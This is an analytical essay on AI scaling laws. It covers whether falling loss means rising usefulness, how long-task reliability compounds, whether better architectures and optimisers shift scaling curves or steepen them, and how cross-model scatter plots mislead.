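Diaz and Madaio draw on social science to argue, on conceptual grounds, that models may not keep getting better for all the people they affect. Showing whether larger models have in fact got worse for particular communities would take measurements. Reporting the loss separately for each kind of text would reveal the problem in the dialect example. It wouldn't resolve the deeper objection, because a model can predict a community's writing very well and still give answers that its members find useless or insulting. The experiments with fixed training data don't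 resolve it either, because they show that models of equal loss are equally capable only on HellaSwag, MMLU and a handful of similar tests.

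## Do diminishing returns in loss mean diminishing returns in usefulness?

Even when a lower loss does make a model more capable, each further drop costs more compute than the one before. Pessimists conclude that AI companies are getting less and less for their money. Optimists answer that the scaling laws are holding. Both sides can be right, because people use "diminishing returns" for three different claims:

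| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Each extra unit of compute lowers the loss by less | read the formula: every falling power law has this property |
| Larger models do worse than the fitted law predicts | train a larger model and compare its loss with the prediction |
| Each extra dollar buys less value | measure what the models are worth to people and what they cost |

The 2020 plots already showed shrinking gains per unit of compute, so these can't be evidence that scaling has recently slowed. Losses above the fitted law's prediction would be evidence of a slowdown. But a developer could make or lose a lot of money on a model whether or not it matches its predicted loss.

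Scaling-law plots don't measure usefulness. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that clear laws exist only for the loss of models on a fixed distribution of text, although people now also use "scaling" for reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better data. Those other kinds of scaling may work well, but the fitted laws don't guarantee that they will.

### The argument of "The Scaling Paradox"

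Toby Ord's complaint about the Chinchilla curve was a side point in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*. The main argument is that the famous plots show remarkably poor returns, and it goes roughly like this:

1. In Kaplan and colleagues' plot, loss falls with compute as C^(−0.050).
2. Halving the loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. The plotted line covers one such halving, from 6 to 3.
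3. If a model's "accuracy" is 1/L, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. The data needed grow as the 11th power, and the number of parameters as the 13th.
4. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if its cost grows that steeply. The powers they usually meet are no higher than 3.
5. The scaling laws are therefore "a proof of poor but predictable scaling".

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord added that a second halving would take another million times the compute, and that a third would "probably" be infeasible.

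The arithmetic is right for Kaplan's curve, but the second halving, from 3 to 1.5, is possible only if the curve has no floor. On the reference curve, halving a loss of 2.17 would mean reaching 1.09, far below the floor. Halving only the reducible loss, the part above the floor, takes about 49 times the compute. The comparison between the two curves is rough because the text and tokenizer differ.

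A halving can require 49 times as much compute, a million times as much or an infinite amount, depending on what is halved, and Ord's choice of 1/L is no more natural than several others. A loss of 6 is equivalent to picking among about 400 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3 to picking among about 20. The millionfold increase in compute that doubled 1/L therefore also cut the number of options by a factor of 20.

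The same thing happens on the reference curve. Going from 6 × 10^21 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP improves the model by very different amounts on different measures:

| Measure of quality | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/L | 0.461 | 0.507 | 10% |
| Typical probability of the right token, e^(−L) | 0.114 | 0.139 | 22% |
| 1/(L − E) | 2.8 | 6.4 | 127% |

All three measures rank models in the same order, and none of them shows what the improvement is worth.

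This also weakens the comparison with computer science. The compute needed to plan a delivery route grows with the number of stops, which is a natural measure of the problem's size. Quality has no natural unit, so how fast compute grows with quality depends on how quality is defined. On the same Kaplan line, compute grows exponentially with quality if quality is ln(1/L), but only in proportion to it if quality is (1/L)^20.

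In Ord's own history of the GPT models, a small percentage fall in loss evidently went with a big change in what people could do with the models. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before. Under Kaplan's exponent, a 70-fold increase in compute lowers loss by only 19%, yet Ord calls both leaps "very perceptible". Some of the improvement came from better methods.

### Small gains per step, large gains per task

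One way a small improvement can matter a lot is through long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple model, which applies the arithmetic of exact-match scoring to whole tasks. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and one mistake ruins the task, the longest task completed with probability s, found by solving p^H = s, has about

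H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. With p = 99%, the model completes 69 steps half the time. With p = 99.5%, it completes 138. Half a percentage point doubles the length because it halves the error rate.

| Success per step | Steps completed 50% of the time | 80% of the time | 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 95% | 14 | 4 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
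| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |

On a test made of single steps, progress from 99% to 99.9% accuracy would look like a small improvement. On long tasks, it lets a model finish tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. For anyone who needs reliable work, though, the last column shows a much shorter limit. A model that finishes 69-step tasks half the time is 99% reliable only for a single step.

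The returns to compute may still diminish. Suppose the error rate per step shrinks in proportion to the reducible loss on the reference curve. Task length then grows with compute C as C^0.1785, so doubling it takes the same 49 times the compute as halving the reducible loss. For task length to grow in proportion to compute, the error rate would have to fall as the 5.6th power of the reducible loss. Nobody has shown that it falls that fast in general, and errors on the steps that matter could fall more slowly than the average loss. The formula shows that a short test can miss progress, but not how much progress a given amount of compute will produce.

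### A test with nothing to work out

Sinha and colleagues also ran an experiment that required no planning or knowledge from the models. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The researchers could make the task as long as they liked without making any step harder.

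They first tested models from two open families, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion), with one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. The larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, and the gains from size showed no sign of shrinking. The team sensibly did not fit a scaling law, since they had at most four sizes per family.

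A separate test gave models all the words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than six words. Models that reason before answering did far better. The last column below is what the formula implies if every step is equally reliable:

| Model (2025) | Steps in one turn | Implied success per step |
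|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by less than 0.2 percentage points per step but by a factor of 18 in task length. It would be hard to tell them apart with a test of a few hundred single steps. But the models differ in training and in how much they reason, so the gap doesn't measure the return on training compute. A model can also, in principle, add a list in parallel, so "steps" only loosely describes what happens inside it.

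### Where independence fails

Qwen3-32B, the best model without written reasoning, fell below 50% overall accuracy within 15 turns. If it had stayed at even 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Its per-turn accuracy must therefore have dropped, and the turn-by-turn results confirm this.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns that the model sees. With every earlier answer corrected, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the record accounts for some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as they planted more wrong answers as the model's own. Larger models handled long records better, but not the planted errors. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

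Real tasks can break the assumption in the other direction, because a worker who notices a mistake can often fix it. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* proposes a version of the simple model in which an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Under that model, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time would be 3.1 times shorter than those it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found them roughly 5 times shorter, in tests mostly of software work. This suggests that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. A mix of easy and hard tasks at each length would produce the same pattern, because the agents that haven't failed after the first hour are disproportionately those with easy tasks.

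In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord says that a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton has fairly convincingly shown falling failure rates. Hamilton's figures for the task length that agents complete 99% of the time differ from the original estimates by a factor of 20, so it is unclear how useful the recent gains are for work that has to be right nearly every time.

### When is a shrinking gain worth buying?

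Ord doesn't claim that scaling was a bad bet. Forethought's essay concedes that early believers saw a lot of room to scale up, since a big company could afford training runs thousands of times larger than any before, and that the reward might be a system able to replace more than half of human labour. It also concedes that financial returns may rise much faster than technical measures of quality.

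If a model is worth far more than it costs to train, spending more can be worthwhile even when returns diminish. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train is worth $100 million to its users, and that value grows only as C^0.1785. Spending $10 million raises the value to $151 million, so the extra $9 million adds $51 million. Spending $100 million raises it to $228 million, so the next $90 million adds only $77 million. Returns diminish throughout, but each extra dollar adds more than a dollar of value until the budget reaches about $33 million.

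If value rises faster than quality, the limit moves further out. When value grows as the m-th power of 1/L, it grows with compute as C^(m/20) on Kaplan's line, so returns would increase if m were above 20. If value instead grows as a power of 1/(L − E) on the reference curve, the threshold is 5.6. These powers are high, but value could rise that steeply over some range, though not forever, as a program goes from useless to useful.

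A dollar also buys more compute over time. Lu (2026) argues in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that diminishing returns are best understood as a growing burden that efficiency gains must offset. On the reference curve, getting 49 times the compute from the same budget takes 5.6 doublings of efficiency. At one doubling every 16 months, a rate Lu quotes for image-recognition algorithms between 2012 and 2019, those doublings would take seven and a half years.

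In practice, developers increased their budgets. Ord cites estimates that training compute grew fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three, which together raised effective compute 12-fold a year. At that pace, even a millionfold increase takes under six years. This is how Ord reconciles rapid progress over time with poor progress per unit of resources, though developers still have to pay for the fourfold growth in training compute.

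On whether value has kept up with compute, Ben West raised two OpenAI graphs in the thread, which show both compute and revenue roughly tripling each year. He noted that if an hour of human work always costs the same, a task twice as long is worth only twice as much, which can't offset compute costs that more than double. He thought this argument was too simple, and asked for evidence on how value changes with capability.

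Ord replied that the graphs imply revenue rising in proportion to compute, and found it implausible that such a messy relationship would have an exponent so close to 1. More likely, revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. Nick Laing called the graphs cherry-picked and predicted that the pattern wouldn't last. The objections are sound, because two series that grow together for a couple of years don't show how much a further tenfold increase in compute would earn. The same data also don't show that value is lagging.

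Costs per task are just as uncertain. In *The Scaling Series*, Ord asks whether the cost of running agents is growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do. If task length and cost both triple each year, agents stay equally competitive with human workers. If cost grows faster, they become less competitive even as the record task length rises. The data were too limited to answer the question, and in a thread by Tremlett and Ord, Ord describes the result as weak evidence of a noisy trend.

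In February 2026, Ord forecast that compute scaling would keep helping AI progress, but about half as much as it had since 2020, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027. He was neutral on whether the pretraining laws would keep holding, so a new data point exactly on the predicted curve would neither support nor refute his forecast.

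## Does a better method shift the scaling curve or change its slope?

The reference curve assumes a fixed recipe, but developers keep trying new architectures, optimisers and ways of preparing text. A better recipe has its own, lower scaling curve. Its value for larger models depends on whether the two curves stay parallel or spread apart, which is hard to judge by eye.

### Parallel curves and steeper curves

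Suppose the old method follows L = E + K × C^(−γ). A constant-factor shift saves the same multiple of compute, k, at every scale. The new method reaches with compute C the loss that the old one reaches with k × C:

L_new(C) = L_old(kC) = E + K × k^(−γ) × C^(−γ)

The coefficient falls and the exponent stays the same. In an exponent change, the new method follows a steeper power law:

L_new(C) = E + K′ × C^(−γ′), with γ′ larger than γ

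Compute-equivalent gain measures both kinds of improvement in the same unit. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) define it in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* as the compute a baseline method needs divided by the compute a more efficient method needs for the same performance. They credit the idea to Davidson and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 to quantify improvements made after training.

For a constant-factor shift, the gain is k everywhere. For an exponent change, if the two curves meet at compute C₀, the gain is

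gain(C) = (C/C₀)^(γ′/γ − 1)

where C is the compute spent on the new method. The table applies three invented improvements to the reference curve. One saves two thirds of the compute everywhere, one has an exponent of 0.20 and matches the old loss at 6 × 10^19 FLOP, and one lowers the floor by 0.03 nats.

| Improvement | Measure | 6 × 10^19 FLOP | 6 × 10^21 FLOP | 6 × 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
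| Threefold saving | drop in loss | 0.143 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| | gain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exponent of 0.20 | drop in loss | 0 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| | gain | 1 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Lower floor | drop in loss | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| | gain | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.3 |

The threefold compute saving stays the same even as the vertical gap between the curves shrinks to a fifth of its original size. The gap shrinks because the curve flattens, so tripling the compute lowers the loss by less. Someone who looked only at the drop in loss would think the saving was wearing off. With the steeper exponent, the vertical gap also shrinks after peaking at about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, although the compute saving keeps growing.

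Gaps between scaling curves have to be read horizontally, by comparing the compute at the new method's point with the compute at which the old curve reaches the same loss.

At 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the three improvements look almost identical. Each lowers the loss by about 0.03 nats and gives a compute gain of about 3. At 6 × 10^27 FLOP, the gain is still 3 for the method with the constant saving, but about 9 for the one with the steeper exponent. Beyond roughly that point, the old method can't match the one with the lower floor however much compute it uses, so the gain is undefined.

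### Short ranges and small errors

Measuring at several scales helps only if the scales are far apart. Between 6 × 10^19 and 6 × 10^20 FLOP, the curve for a constant saving of 1.12 times stays within 0.016 nats of the curve with the exponent of 0.20. Imperfect tuning can easily cause an error of that size. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026), doubling the warm-up period, during which the learning rate rises to its peak, lowered a small model's loss by 0.016.

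Reading the gap horizontally also magnifies errors in the loss, and more so for better models. On the reference curve, a lead of 0.01 nats is equivalent to 7% more compute at 6 × 10^19 FLOP, 17% more at 6 × 10^21 and 45% more at 6 × 10^23. Qiu, Chen and colleagues make the same point in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) for a power law with no floor and an exponent of 0.05, where a 2% difference in loss becomes a 40% difference in estimated compute. The horizontal gap is still the right thing to measure, but anyone who reports it to two decimal places should explain how precise the losses were.

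### The view that methods only shift curves

The idea that better methods lower a scaling curve without changing its slope goes back to *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017). The team, at Baidu, trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of the available data. The subsets roughly doubled in size at each step and spanned two to three orders of magnitude. For each one, the team searched for the best model size. Error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents from about 0.07 to 0.35 depending on the domain. Within a domain, better architectures and optimisers lowered the curve but did not change the exponent.

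This fits the popular theory that the data determine the scaling law. But Hestness and colleagues could easily have missed a small change in slope. Their exponent for machine translation was about 0.128, so a thousandfold increase in data divides the error by 2.42. An exponent of 0.135 would divide it by 2.54, a difference of only 5%.

Their horizontal axis also shows the amount of data, whereas most arguments about scaling today concern compute. The compute exponent depends on how loss falls with both data and model size, so a new architecture could change the slope of the compute curve without changing the data exponent.

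A parallel shift can be equivalent to a large increase in data. With an exponent of 0.128, a method that lowers error by 10% at every dataset size has the same effect as training on 2.3 times as much data.

### Where did the efficiency gains come from?

Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

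| Modern choice | Alternative | Compute saved by the modern choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block | rescaling them after | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, which adapts the step for each parameter | plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 times |
| Learning-rate schedule | other common schedules | less than 1.05 times |

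The modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old one, but multiplying the gains from the individual changes, including the switch to transformers from an older design, gives 21.7. For the changes made since 2017, the combined gain was only 1.33, while the product is 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to swapping parts one at a time, which exaggerates the gain from each change because an old part works worse in a modern model than in the model it was designed for.

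The size of that shortfall depends on how you measure it. The combined figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from fitted scaling curves. Individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9 instead, and 2.7 is closer to 3.55 than 1.33 is.

### The LSTM exception

The older design was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory. To see whether gains depend on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of up to 29 million on the same text. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats and fitted a power law to the best runs at each level of compute:

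| Model | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |
| Transformer with four post-2017 changes reversed | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 0.067 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5, which looks like a real change of slope. The two transformers had nearly the same slope. For transformers, the slope was also nearly the same with AdamW as with plain gradient descent.

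The exponents 0.093 and 0.089 can be called "nearly the same" only over a short range of compute. They differ by more than the stated fitting error, which is at most 0.001, though Gundlach and colleagues think tuning is a larger source of uncertainty. If the difference were real, the modern transformer's advantage would almost double over a millionfold increase in compute.

Outside evidence supports a large gain from transformers. Sanderson and colleagues compared published translation systems and found that a transformer matched or beat the best earlier model with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, compared with the earlier model's 7.7 × 10^19. From this and a second comparison, they estimated a gain of 20 to 50 times. It is less clear whether the slopes differ. Some researchers read Kaplan and colleagues' results as showing that LSTMs and transformers scale alike, with losses that differ by a constant factor,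 but Droppo and Elibol found steeper curves for transformers in speech modelling.

The weakest part of the work is the extrapolation. By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer in the experiment used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. Extending the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's figure for large training runs in 2023, means extrapolating by a factor of about 65,000. At that scale, the total gain over LSTMs is 3,360 times: a factor of 352 from switching to transformers, 3.7 from the Kaplan-to-Chinchilla change in how developers divide compute, and 2.6 from everything else. With the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, making the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents a quarter smaller lowers the total to 485 times, and making it a quarter larger raises the total to 35,860 times.

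The LSTM curve might also be too flat. Few people have studied how to tune LSTMs as they grow, and if the larger ones were badly tuned, the gap would widen for that reason alone. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this. They also didn't test changes to the training data, which may matter a lot. The measured widening from 7.9 to 29 is better evidence than any number for 2023, but it comes from tiny models.

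### Progress compared with what?

If some methods have steeper curves than others, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They assume this design halves the compute needed at every scale and developers train these models with exponentially growing budgets.

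Compared with an ordinary transformer, the gain is 2 every year, so it doesn't grow. Compared with an LSTM, the gain grows by 63% a year even if nobody invents anything new, because the curves are further apart at each year's larger budget. An estimate of yearly algorithmic progress therefore needs a named baseline, and fast progress measured against a very old one doesn't imply that current methods are improving.

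### Do new optimisers keep their lead?

Optimisers are a cleaner test than architectures because researchers can keep the model and the training text the same. AdamW, the standard choice, sets the size of each parameter's step separately. Newer alternatives such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo work on whole matrices of parameters at once. Several papers have claimed that such methods halve the compute needed for training.

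Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For each model size, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the amount of data. They used the curve to work out how much data AdamW would have needed to match another optimiser's loss, then divided that by the amount the other optimiser had used. This is a horizontal reading, with data instead of compute on the axis.

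Much of the advantage claimed for rivals to AdamW came from weak baselines. In a widely copied training recipe, adjusting AdamW's learning rate alone made a model with 100 million parameters train up to twice as fast. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, the best rivals trained small models 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup fell to about 1.1 times, and average benchmark scores no longer improved. However, the speedup grew when a model of a given size trained on more data, so whether an optimiser's advantage shrinks or grows with scale depends on whether "scale" means model size or amount of data.

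Wen and colleagues also warn against comparing optimisers partway through training, because their loss curves can cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of a run. The loss curve from one run is not a scaling curve, and its slope is weak evidence about larger models.

Suppose a new optimiser's compute saving falls from a factor of 1.4 at 0.13 billion parameters to 1.1 at 1.2 billion. If data grow in proportion to model size, its scaling exponent would be about 0.169, compared with 0.1785 for the reference curve. If that trend continued, the new optimiser would look worse than the old one at a somewhat larger scale.

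Qiu and colleagues worked out how to adjust the learning rate and weight decay as models get wider and deeper. With these rules, the savings from Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed close to 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With badly scaled settings, the advantage disappeared quickly as the models grew. The researchers suspect that differences in tuning explain most of the conflicting results, including another group's finding of a steady twofold saving for Muon.

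Qiu and colleagues' explanation is plausible. Wen and colleagues predicted good settings for large models from smaller ones rather than tuning every large model from scratch. The one prediction they checked, for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, was accurate. Slightly worse predictions for Muon would make its advantage fade in the same way. Nobody has run the two sets of experiments side by side, so the explanation remains a guess.

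A steady saving over this range also limits how much the slope can have changed. If Muon's exponent were 0.20 against 0.1785 for AdamW, a saving of 1.4 at 190 million parameters would have grown to about 2.3 at 1.4 billion, again assuming that data grows in proportion to parameters. An exponent of 0.180 would have raised the saving to only 1.45, an increase too small for any experiment so far to detect reliably.

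### Can an optimiser change the exponent?

The obvious approach is to fit a separate scaling law for each optimiser and compare the exponents. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, tried it with models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters:

| Optimiser | α | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.49 | 0.38 | 2.11 |
| Muon | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.90 |
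| Scion | 0.34 | 0.24 | 1.80 |

Taken literally, the fits give AdamW the steepest curve and the highest floor. The difference in floors is reason enough to doubt them, since the entropy of a text can't depend on the optimiser. When Volkova and colleagues refitted the law with one run left out at a time, the constants shifted a lot but the curves hardly moved. AdamW's A, for instance, was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612. A higher floor and a steeper exponent compensate for each other, as they do on the reference curve. Wen and colleagues' prediction that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters therefore deserves little weight, because it was based on separate fits.

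Volkova and colleagues propose a formula in which all optimisers share the same exponents and floor:

L = E + A/(ρ_N × N)^α + B/(ρ_D × D)^β

The formula gives each optimiser two factors, ρ_N for parameters and ρ_D for data. An optimiser with ρ_N = 1.1 and ρ_D = 1.3 performs as if the model had 10% more parameters and 30% more data. Since compute is proportional to N × D, an AdamW run would need 1.1 × 1.3 = 1.43 times as much compute to reach the same loss. This gain is the same at every scale, so the formula describes a constant-factor shift.

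This version extrapolated much better than the separate fits. The result shows that a constant factor is enough to describe the data so far, and that apparent differences in fitted exponents are poor evidence that the true exponents differ. It doesn't prove that the exponents are equal, because the formula assumes they are.

Two papers study this question with toy models and reach opposite answers. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) uses random-feature regression, which trains only a network's last layer and leaves the first random. On data whose patterns weaken at about the rate seen in language, plain gradient descent had a scaling exponent of 0.12, and a stand-in for Muon had one of 0.31. Gradient descent learns strong patterns quickly and weak ones very slowly, while the Muon stand-in learns them at more equal rates. Larger models contain more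 weak patterns, so the gap between the two methods grows with model size.

However, the experiment stopped gradient descent after 2,000 steps. With enough steps, gradient descent would in principle reach the best solution to this kind of problem too, so part of the difference in exponents may reflect unfinished training. Ramani and Jain say it is an open question whether the effect carries over to large language models.

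Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, trained a single layer to choose among 128 classes. They split its loss into two parts, one from weights that are too small to give confident answers and one from weights that point in slightly wrong directions. During a run with plain gradient descent, both parts fell with an exponent of about a third. With Adam, the optimiser that AdamW is based on, the confidence part fell faster, with an exponent of 0.48, and the direction part hardly fell, with an exponent of 0.08.

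A higher learning rate reduces the confidence part and increases the direction part. When Lee and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each amount of data, the final loss fell with an exponent of 0.341 for both optimisers. The exponents matched because, within a run, twice the confidence exponent plus the direction exponent came to about 1 in all seven optimisers they tested, so an optimiser with a larger exponent for one part had a smaller exponent for the other.

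This result requires cutting Adam's learning rate to about a third each time the data grow a hundredfold, while the best rate for plain gradient descent barely changes. Someone who kept Adam's rate fixed would measure a flatter slope and wrongly attribute it to the optimiser. The same mistake could account for much of the disagreement over Muon.

Neither toy model settles what happens in a real transformer. I find the constant-factor account more convincing for now, because differences in slope keep disappearing after careful retuning. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (Hägele, Hernández-Cano et al., 2026) gives another example of a constant-factor improvement. Its method controls the size and direction of the weights separately, and in mixture-of-experts models it reached AdamW's loss with about half the compute across a wide range of budgets.

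### "Only a constant" and "a better exponent"

Even if new methods merely shift the curve, they can matter a lot, because developers can make one shift after another. People who overlook this sometimes conclude that new methods don't matter much. If developers found a new threefold saving every year, and the savings multiplied in full, the total saving after five years would be 3^5 = 243-fold. On the reference curve, that would divide the reducible loss by 2.7 with no increase in budget.

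A better exponent needs far more compute to produce as large a saving. The method with an exponent of 0.20 needs about 320 times more compute for each doubling of its saving. To reach a 243-fold saving, it would need more than 10^19 times the compute at which it first matched the old method, which is more than any developer will ever use.

Each shift gives a one-time saving, so the savings keep compounding only if researchers keep finding new shifts. Gundlach and colleagues' ablations also suggest that the combined saving from several methods is smaller than the product of the savings measured separately.

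The opposite mistake is to conclude that a new method scales better because there is a gap between two small models, or because the gap widens a little with scale. Any gap at a single scale is compatible with a parallel shift. Over a tenfold range, a slightly undertuned baseline is enough to change a curve's slope, and the claimed advantage then grows with every power of ten of extrapolation.

A method whose advantage grows with scale can also look bad in small tests. When Sanderson and colleagues trained small language models of two sizes, techniques they expected to help mainly at high compute made the smaller models worse and roughly matched the baseline in the larger ones. A laboratory that tested only the smaller size would have rejected them. But these results don't show that the techniques beat the baseline at larger scales. Showing that would take larger runs, with the technique and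 the baseline both retuned at each scale and the gap between them measured in compute.

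## Do scatter plots of many models against compute show a scaling law?

A cross-model scatter plot uses published benchmark scores, often for hundreds of models, so nobody has to retune methods at every scale. With compute on a log axis, a line often fits the points well, and people read its slope as the gain from another tenfold increase in compute.

The models in these scatter plots were trained with different recipes, whereas a scaling experiment keeps the recipe fixed. The models with the most compute also tend to be newer, with cleaner training text, more careful tuning and more post-training, so the slope includes the effects of all of these.

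### A line that is twice too steep

Suppose a benchmark score rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute under a fixed recipe. Better methods add another 8 points a year, and the leading developers quadruple their compute each year.

| Year | Compute | Points from compute | Points from methods | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 34 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 16 | 48 |
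| 3 | 64 | 18 | 24 | 62 |

At this pace, compute takes 1.66 years to grow tenfold, and methods add 13 points in that time. The line through these models therefore rises by 23 points per tenfold increase in compute, and every model lies exactly on it. A reader would expect 100 times the compute to add 47 points, but a developer who used 100 times as much today, with today's methods, would gain 20.

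If both trends continue, the line does forecast the best score 3.3 years from now, when frontier compute will have grown 100-fold. But its slope changes if either trend does. If compute only doubled each year, the line would steepen to 37 points per tenfold increase in compute, even though yearly progress would have slowed from 14 points to 11.

Real data have the same problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Compute grew as methods improved, so the paper estimates the effect of compute only within families of Llama models (Meta's open models) that share a recipe. On average, ten times the compute added 0.39 units, while better methods added about 0.30 units a year at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of notable models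 grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a line through frontier models would rise by 0.87 units per tenfold increase in compute, more than twice the 0.39 units due to compute itself.

### A line that is too flat

Small recent models bias the slope the other way. In the invented example, a model with 100 units of compute in year 0 scores 40, and a model with 1 unit in year 3 scores 44. A line through these two points falls by 2 points per tenfold increase in compute, although more compute would have raised both models' scores.

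For any set of models that follows the example's rules,

slope of the line = 10 + 8 × (years later per tenfold increase in compute)

The term in brackets is the slope of a line fitted to release date against the logarithm of compute. It is 1.66 for the frontier models and −1.5 for the last pair. The plot gives the right answer of 10 only if release date and compute are unrelated, which is unlikely when developers release both giant models and small, cheap ones.

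In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found a similar pair. Google's Flan UL2 used about 10^23.1 FLOP and scored 16.6% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, after a correction for guessing. Nvidia's later Minitron 4B scored 18.0% with 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute. Some of these reductions in compute may be smaller than they look, because small models sometimes learn from larger "teacher" models, whose compute such plots leave out.

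### Which models appear, and where

Kearns (2026) warns in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. This can flatten the line on a scatter plot of released models. Suppose models with 1 unit of compute score 45 on average, models with 100 units score 65, and scores at each level follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If developers release only models that score above 50, the averages for released models are about 56 and 66. The apparent gain per tenfold increase in compute falls from 10 points to 5 because the weak small models are missing.

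Compute figures are a weak point too. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as 6ND, but developers of large closed models rarely publish N or D. For these models, Mertens and colleagues could find only estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI, which they consider very uncertain. Closed frontier models released in 2026 seem to have no published compute estimates, so anyone who plots them should say where the numbers came from.

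Random errors in compute estimates spread the points sideways, which flattens the fitted line. If true compute typically varies by a factor of 10 around its average and the estimates are typically off by a factor of 3, a true slope of 10 points appears as about 8. But if an outsider estimates a model's compute partly from how good the model is, its point moves closer to the line and the fit looks better than it should.

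Even accurate compute figures can leave out relevant compute. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), the Phi models look unusually efficient, probably because their figures exclude the compute that other models used to write Phi's training text. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute those models use while answering.

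Benchmark questions can also leak into training data, where a model can memorise the answers. Later models have had more chances to be trained on an old benchmark, and they tend to use more compute. If leaks added 2 points a year in the invented example, the line through frontier models would steepen by another 3.3 points per tenfold increase in compute.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for leaks from AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems. They checked whether models released after the problems came out scored higher on them than predicted from their results on MATH-500, an older maths test. Across 90 models, the difference was positive but not significant (p = 0.15). This doesn't rule out a modest leak, and the test would also miss a leak if MATH-500 answers had been leaking at a growing rate.

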